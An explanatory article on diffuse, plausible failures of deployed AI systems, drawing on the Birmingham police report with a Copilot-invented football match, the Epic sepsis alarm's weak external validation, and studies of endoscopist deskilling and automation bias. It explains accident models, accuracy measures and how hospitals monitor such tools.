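# Diffuse, plausible failures of deployed AI systems and how they are detected

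## What makes an AI failure diffuse and plausible

Diffuse, plausible failures are safety failures of AI systems in everyday use. A wrong result looks like ordinary work, several people or programs pass it along, and no single fault explains the resulting harm. In a small example from October 2025, West Midlands Police were advising Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which gives the city council safety advice on sports grounds, about a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force's report of 24 October mentioned an earlier Maccabi match in Britain, against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, that never took place. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that an interviewee had traced the sentence to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

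The false sentence included an opponent, a competition and a date, as a true one would. Some of the report's material had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and the officer who commanded intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report. On 6 January 2026 the chief constable told MPs that the force had not used AI for the report, a statement he withdrew later that month.

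The advisory group first advised giving the Maccabi fans no tickets on 16 October, eight days before the report, so the invented match did not by itself keep them out. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that senior officers repeated them. The AI's contribution to the decision is hard to determine. In August 2026 the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, was still investigating the former chief constable and four others.

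A *diffuse failure* is one that several components, people or steps produce together, with no single faulty output that explains it. A *plausible failure* is a wrong result that looks enough like a normal one for people to accept it. The two often occur together, but not always. For example, one invented date in an otherwise sound summary is plausible without being diffuse, and a slow collapse of service across several data centres can be diffuse and obvious.

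### Four features

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) gives the fullest recent description of diffuse, plausible failures and identifies four features. They are plausible because they resemble ordinary operations so closely that users and organisations overlook them. They are distributed across models, the software that retrieves documents for those models, tools, interfaces, operators and institutions. They extend over time, because risk builds up across conversations, memory updates and retraining. For example, an assistant with persistent memory may store a misleading passage and retrieve it weeks later as if it were established fact. Finally, they damage the means of correction, meaning the people and procedures that would otherwise have caught the error.

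The main mechanism proposed for the damage to correction is *calibration debt*, a growing gap between how far people rely on a system and how far its accuracy justifies relying on it. Most uses go well, so reliance grows, and severe failures are too rare to reduce it again. The result is *overreliance*, which means people accept the system's output more often than its accuracy in that situation warrants. A reviewer who has approved two hundred good drafts has little reason to read the next one closely, but the organisation still records that a human reviewed it.

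The paper is a perspective piece and explicitly makes no estimate of how common these failures are. Its view that many of the most consequential failures are now of this type is therefore a judgement. That judgement is hard to test, because a failure that passes for normal work is rarely caught and so rarely counted. The four features also come in degrees. The Birmingham report clearly shows plausibility and distribution, but much less build-up over time. People delayed the correction there by denying that they had used AI, which is different from a tool weakening their ability to check. The paper uses the four features to introduce a longer scheme of five layers of "integrity", from the handling of evidence to the wider information environment.

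### Older ideas about failure

Engineers and sociologists had described most of this before language models came into use.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to define a term cloud engineers use for harmful faults that health checks miss. A system is in gray failure when at least one application using it detects that it is unhealthy while the system's own monitor reports it as healthy. The paper calls this mismatch *differential observability*. In one case, virtual machines (the software computers that customers rent in a data centre) had severe network trouble, for instance because of a driver bug. The monitor relied on heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is still running, which travelled by a local path that bypassed the faulty connection. Nothing triggered a repair until a customer complained. The paper also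 describes a typical progression from a minor fault that the system absorbs, to gray failure, to a complete breakdown that the monitor detects.

Monitoring is usually one defence among several. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares the defences around a hazardous technology to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, operators and procedures all have holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes in many layers briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as the Chernobyl operators who broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Other holes come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts. Designers and managers create these conditions, which may lie dormant for years.

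Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object that the Swiss cheese model assumes failure is random. Reason's picture of holes lining up does invite that reading, but he writes that mishaps, "far from being random", fall into recurrent patterns. A latent condition such as understaffing can weaken several layers of defence together, so that they offer much less protection than their number suggests.

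People can also leave a known weakness uncorrected because they have grown used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this *normalisation of deviance*: people accept a departure from expected performance again and again until it counts as normal. Her *System Effects* compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, seventeen years apart. Before Challenger, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Before Columbia, pieces of foam had repeatedly struck the craft. Engineers received mixed signals, since a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Other signals were weak, because they came from odd events that seemed unlikely to recur, and some came so often that engineers took them for normal operation. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the problem was tolerable. NASA's formal pre-launch review was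 adversarial and open to all, but its members still accepted the damage because they depended on the project groups for their engineering information. Days after the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam and told the press, "We were comfortable with it." Calibration debt is similar, in that people treat a run of acceptable outcomes as knowledge of the risk.

A physical part failed on both shuttles, but some accidents happen without any part failing. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on arrival. According to the accepted explanation, its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated the signals as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the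 software both met their specifications, but the designers had missed the interaction between them.

Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can have either without the other, so safety is a property of the whole system and can't be established by checking one component at a time. A language model with excellent test scores and a reviewer who follows the procedure exactly may still be unsafe together.

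Her other main example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, shows how people can lack the information they need to prevent an accident. The ship left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them, so he assumed that a crewman had closed them. This was a *silent failure*, one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. Some AI systems go further and turn an internal error into fluent, false output, a pattern called *fail-plausible*.

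### What to test and what to count

If safety is a property of the whole system, a test's scope matters. *Model-level evaluation* tests a model's outputs on fixed inputs, apart from the product and the people who use it. *Socio-technical evaluation* tests the model together with its software, users, procedures and organisation. Kroll and colleagues treat benchmark scores, including those for fairness and alignment, as properties of a component, and consider good scores necessary but not sufficient to establish safety. One of their examples is a healthcare model that helped select high-risk patients for extra care, using past costs as a stand-in for medical need. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how ill they were. It could still have passed a test of how well it predicted costs. Socio-technical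 evaluation, however, has no natural boundary. Kroll and colleagues count incentives and "political-economic forces" as parts of an AI system, and nobody can test all of that before a launch.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's use contributed to harm, though laws and databases set their own thresholds. Applying this definition requires judging whether the AI's use helped cause the harm. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classes the Birmingham case as an incident because a malfunction influenced a decision that harmed a community. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) states, in a summary labelled "AI generated", that the false information led to the ban, but Cooke's dates do not support such a simple explanation.

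A *near miss* is a failure that somebody caught or that happened to cause no harm. A few years before the Zeebrugge disaster, one of the *Herald*'s sister ships crossed from Dover with her bow doors open and arrived safely. Reason argues that unless an organisation analyses near misses in detail, it cannot know where safe operation ends until it has an accident.

*Time to detection* is the time from the start of a failure until someone recognises it, and it depends on whether they have to notice an error or trace it to the AI system. In Birmingham, a newspaper had publicly questioned the police report's accuracy within thirty days. The chief constable didn't learn that Copilot had supplied the invented match until about eleven weeks after the report, according to the letter to MPs quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*. The delay matters more when a system handles many cases.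 A tool that processes 1,000 documents a day and gets 1% of them wrong produces 300 bad documents in thirty days and 770 in eleven weeks.

### Small errors in long chains

AI systems increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task through a long series of actions, and here a small error rate goes a long way. Suppose each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the errors are independent of one another, and nothing corrects them. The probability that every step succeeds is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For 20 steps that are each 99% reliable,

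0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If each step of a 20-step task is 99% reliable and errors are independent, about 82% of runs are free of error. At 100 steps, the error-free share falls to 37%. For 99% of the 20-step runs to be free of error, each step would need to be about 99.95% reliable.

Both assumptions usually fail in practice. Without independence, the share of clean runs depends on how the errors overlap. If each of the twenty steps still has a 1% error rate, 99% of runs are clean when all the steps fail on the same hard inputs and no others, but only 80% are clean when no two steps ever fail in the same run. Linked errors can therefore raise the share of clean runs. But a bad run is then wrong in many places, possibly in a consistent way, so comparing one step with another may reveal nothing.

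Correction changes the result much more. A check after every step that finds and repairs nine in ten errors cuts the error rate per step to 0.1% and raises the success rate of the whole chain to 98%. That calculation treats all errors as equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of them are plausible and always get past the check, while it still catches nine in ten of the obvious ones. The chain then succeeds about 90% of the time, and ten out of every eleven remaining errors are plausible. These numbers are only illustrations, but any check that works better on obvious errors than on plausible ones leaves fewer errors overall and a larger share of plausible ones among them.

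A second check helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors together let 1% through if their misses are independent, but the full 10% if they miss the same ones. Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying small failure probabilities in this way gives organisations a false sense of control. Extra safeguards can also cause damage. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium, installed as an additional safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant.

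Small faults do more damage when a task has many parallel parts, just as they do when it has many sequential steps. Huang and colleagues consider a request that fans out to *m* servers through a network with *n* core switches. The probability that the request passes through a given switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)*ᵐ*, or 99.7% with four switches and twenty servers. If that switch silently drops packets, it can delay almost every request, although it carries only about a quarter of the traffic. An AI product that assembles one answer from many documents or tools is similarly exposed to a single bad source.

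### Four questions for each case

An account of a diffuse failure has to answer four questions, the first of which is how the failure arose. Leveson points out that the choice of a "root cause" is arbitrary, and that investigators often stop at an event that is familiar or politically acceptable. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains that the accident model investigators start from also shapes what they find. In the Birmingham case, an investigator could stop at Copilot, at whoever failed to look up the match, or at the route by which the report bypassed the intelligence staff.

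Failures differ in how long they go undetected, depending on whose timeline is used, and in whether a monitor, an employee, a user or an outsider detects them. They also differ in why the checks missed them. There may have been no checks, people may have bypassed them, or the checks may have been unable to detect that kind of error. The checks may also have worked, but the person who saw the warning had grown used to it.

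## A hospital sepsis alarm that scored well and missed patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for hospice care. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early sepsis resembles many milder conditions. Hospitals therefore want software that continuously checks every patient's record and warns staff of likely cases. The Epic Sepsis Model does this at hundreds of American hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, think it may be the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

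Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released the first version of the alarm in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from the patient's record, such as antibiotic orders, and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician who helped evaluate the model, said in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours.

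Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold from 5 to 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the same threshold at two county emergency departments, where the alert interrupts doctors and nurses as they open the patient's chart. They must then decide whether to examine the patient again, order tests or dismiss the warning. A score of 6 is supposed to mean a 6% risk of sepsis. If it does, a threshold of 6 will produce many false alarms by design.

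The sepsis model came with Epic's medical records software, which hospitals already used. Hundreds of them adopted the model before anyone outside Epic had tested it adequately.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

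An AUC involves no alert threshold, so judging how useful the alerts are to a nurse requires two other measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alarm flags. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis.

In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine published an outside test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (6.6%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%.

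The positive predictive value follows from three numbers. Prevalence is 6.6% and sensitivity is 33%. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of patients without sepsis whom the model flagged anyway, is 6,128 out of 35,903, or 17.1%. Then

PPV = (0.066 × 0.33) / (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.171) ≈ 0.12.

In 1,000 stays, about 66 patients have sepsis and the alarm flags 22 of them. It also flags about 160 of the 934 patients who don't have it. So 22 of about 182 alerts are correct, a predictive value of 12%. That figure depends heavily on how common sepsis is. At a hospital with half as much of it, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give a predictive value of about 6%, and the AUC would not change. The AUC is also called the C-statistic, and *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (2015) recommends reporting sensitivity together with a measure of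 false alerts for this reason.

Even the 12% figure overstates the alarm's usefulness, because doctors had already recognised many of the patients it flagged correctly. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in good time, so the hospital would have had to respond to 38 flagged stays to find one patient with sepsis whom staff were not already treating promptly. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that if staff re-examined patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would examine 109 patients per case. Seeing mostly false alarms causes *alert fatigue*, in which people start to dismiss alarms without reading them, including the correct ones.

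Nurses notice false alarms, but a missed patient produces no alert. Either a doctor recognises the sepsis anyway, or the patient gets worse and the record shows another case of a common and dangerous illness, with nothing to suggest that the software failed. The misses were a silent failure in the strict sense, and finding them took a review of thousands of records, roughly three years after the model's release.

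### Epic's reply

Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study. A spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives.

A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have pushed the sensitivity below 33% and left the AUC at 0.63. The threshold used, 6, was also within the range Epic suggested, so the point about the threshold does little to defend the model.

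A better explanation for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures was that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria as well. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but added, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." A billing code can record that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but to judge an early warning, a hospital also needs to know when the sepsis began.

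### Learning from the doctors' suspicions

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. The antibiotic order enters the record, where the model uses it as an input, and the patient's score rises. An hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation would count this as a prediction made an hour early, but the score rose because the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this *label leakage*, which means that information about the answer gets into the data the model uses to predict it.

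In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing of the scores mattered. They evaluated the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Each evaluation used the highest score a patient had reached before a cut-off point, which they moved earlier each time.

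| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order for a sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance before staff had acted on any suspicion of sepsis, which is when a warning would be most useful. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

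Leakage explains only part of the drop, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data and a harder task. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. By this rough comparison, more than half of the decline comes from predicting earlier, and the rest comes from the Epic model's reliance on what clinicians had done. The practical result for a hospital is much the same. As the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains, information about clinicians' actions can reach the record too late to help them treat anyone sooner.

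The formal onset time for sepsis is late by clinicians' standards. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3, a standard research definition. A model that gives two hours' warning of Sepsis-3 onset could therefore be five hours behind these clinicians, although someone reading a case description may suspect sepsis sooner than a doctor on a busy ward would.

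### The month the patients changed

In April 2020 Michigan switched the alarm off for a different reason. Before the pandemic, fever in a hospital patient was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Covid-19 filled the wards with patients who had fevers from a viral disease, so fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis, but the model's formula stayed the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the case as an example of *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to.

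Nurses reported that there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

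Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which reduced the number of patients by 35% and left a sicker group. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would still have risen to 14%, but alerts rose to 1,363 a day. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, while Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff, and that a routine built for bacterial sepsis may not suit Covid-19 patients.

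This failure took weeks to detect, whereas the missed patients took years, because its effects were noticeable at the bedside. A daily count of patients with alerts might have revealed it sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had reached 15% in the week before Michigan acted.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that a hospital can retrain on data from its own patients. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

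*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems. The new version was clearly better, with an AUC that ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The timing problem had also shrunk a good deal, since the new version's AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures.

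False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, predictive value was between 13% and 26%. Oregon Health & Science University had the highest predictive value, 26%, with an AUC of 0.85. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but a predictive value of 20%, because sepsis was less than a third as common there as at Oregon. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so one hospital cannot rely on another's setting. The old version's performance also varied between hospitals. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

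These results leave out some of the patients who fall ill fastest. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, and the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that window. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 hospital visits in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. It varied even more with the kind of patient. Two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home the same day or soon after. Hardly any of them had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them low. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department,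 the group for whom ward nurses would see the alert.

The way researchers count predictions can change the result further. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, using a copy of the model that had not been retrained locally. When they used only the highest score from each stay, as is usual, the AUC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for each true one. When they checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The usual method takes a patient's highest score from just before onset, whose timing ward staff cannot know in advance, and ignores false alarms earlier in the stay.

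The hourly figure is unusually low. Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 with a similar approach and a four-hour window, though at hospitals that had tuned the model. The more worrying result from Tufts is that the AUC dropped to 0.53 when further alerts were muted for eight hours after the first. Muting is a common remedy for alert fatigue, but a patient who will develop sepsis often triggers a false alarm early on, and the mute that follows can suppress a later, correct alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting, so a hospital that follows their advice should test the alarm with muting on as well as the underlying model.

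### Whether alerts help patients

An alarm with modest accuracy could still save lives if somebody acts on the correct alerts. In reply to critics, Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. A single-centre comparison published in 2023 found a larger drop. Among patients who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after the hospital introduced the score. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the alarm's effect from that of other changes over the same period, and the researchers presented the result as a hypothesis for more rigorous studies to test. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner with the model than without it.

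More recent evidence concerns who receives the alert. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses a related Epic score, the Deterioration Index, which warns that a patient is getting worse for any reason. The group sent these warnings automatically to its rapid response teams, the staff who go to the bedside in an emergency. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that mortality fell by 18%. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes this as an association and notes that the teams were called out more often. The benefit may therefore have come from extra visits by skilled staff as much as from the score's accuracy. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for sepsis alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their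 study to measure deaths, and they call for research on whether the new sepsis model affects deaths.

### How hospitals monitor these tools

Hospitals that take monitoring seriously now usually begin with a silent test, in which the software scores real patients but shows the results to nobody. Mass General Brigham did this before deciding whether to use the new version. Its researchers also calculated the AUC each week for about five and a half months and found no decline.

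Live alerts influence the data used to judge them, and a silent test avoids this problem. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as a case only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a cautious doctor to order both, a patient who would not otherwise have counted may become a confirmed case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their figures, although the rate of sepsis at their four sites did not change noticeably after the alerts went live.

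Finlayson and colleagues want a governance committee to track a deployed model's accuracy and inputs, and clinicians to have an easy way to report alerts that don't match their own judgement. Their checklist covers new laboratory equipment, software updates, changes in billing incentives and newly acquired clinics, any of which can alter the data even if the model stays the same. Some of this monitoring can run automatically. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) describes a system that compares incoming hospital data with earlier data over a rolling 14-day window. It detected the pandemic and changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, but an upgrade to a third test caused no detectable shift.

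A model's slow decline is harder to notice than the effect of a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in its original period. Nurses would be unlikely to report a change of that size spread over nine years.

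Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. Regulators have only recently become more involved. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced the first clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor by the Food and Drug Administration, the US medical regulator, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. By then, Epic's model had been running in hospitals for about eight years.

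Finlayson and colleagues also ask committees to check whether a tool has changed the people who use it. Their example is breast screening, where radiologists who relied too heavily on computer-aided detection became worse at finding disease.

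## Doctors' own detection skill after working with AI

Patients missed by the sepsis alarm depended on a doctor or nurse to recognise the illness. Doing so takes skills that people may use less once software does part of the work. The best-known evidence that such skills can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of endoscopists' work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. Detection software analyses the video during the examination and marks anything that looks like a polyp, the general term for a growth on the bowel wall.

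### A decline at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial of AI in cancer screening, and the software switched on or off automatically by date. Endoscopists therefore still did some examinations without it, which the researchers could compare with examinations from the three months before it was introduced. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies under the new arrangement to give the endoscopists time to adjust. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

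Before the software arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell at all four centres, and the overall fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The endoscopists found about 6 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods, which suggests that they mainly missed less dangerous ones.

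The researchers suspect that people who get used to a decision aid become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using detection software. But the researchers did not observe how the Polish endoscopists searched, and their records did not include how long each endoscopist spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the endoscopists had started to hurry.

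Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the heavier workload could itself have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time.

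The patients also changed, though age and sex explain little of the fall. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to produce a six-point drop, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, far more than the change in median age suggests. The second group also included more men, who have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second group. Other differences are harder to rule out, because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

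An ordinary trial of the software would probably have missed this decline, because such trials compare examinations with and without AI over the same period. In the second period at the Polish centres, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, which looks like a benefit of about three points, although both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that published trials may have overstated the software's benefit for this reason. They could see the fall only because they had records from before the software arrived and because the software was off on some days afterwards. A clinic that always leaves its software on has no unaided examinations to count. Even with these records, the results did not appear until August 2025, more than three years after the period they describe.

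### Later evidence from Norway and Japan

In one of several letters to the journal about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the decline as *skill reallocation*. Endoscopists who can rely on software to spot polyps may practise that task less and attend more to others, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. In this view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

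Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
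|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced group improved while using the software. Its rate stayed somewhat higher afterward, but that difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which endoscopist did each examination.

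The Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't contradict the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. A hospital that uses AI every day is closer to the Polish situation, since its doctors work unaided only during an outage or when the software misses something.

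The Norwegian study could also have missed a real decline. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor overlooks. The less experienced group was on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced endoscopists gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

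*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a single Japanese centre where half of the endoscopy units had the software. Over three years, adenoma detection in examinations without it did not decline. However, in *Reply to Henry and East*, a response to two critics, the research team acknowledges that endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. The team attributes the difference to small numbers and unmeasured differences between the patients. If the two groups did differ in unmeasured ways, comparisons of adenoma detection are less certain too. Present evidence makes a short-term decline in unaided work plausible, but nobody has demonstrated a lasting loss of skill.

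### When the advice is wrong

Doctors also need their own judgement while they are using AI, because its advice is sometimes wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

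The doctors who received faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. If scores on the three cases with sound recommendations were unaffected, the loss on the three with faulty ones was about 28 points. The recommendations were optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors.

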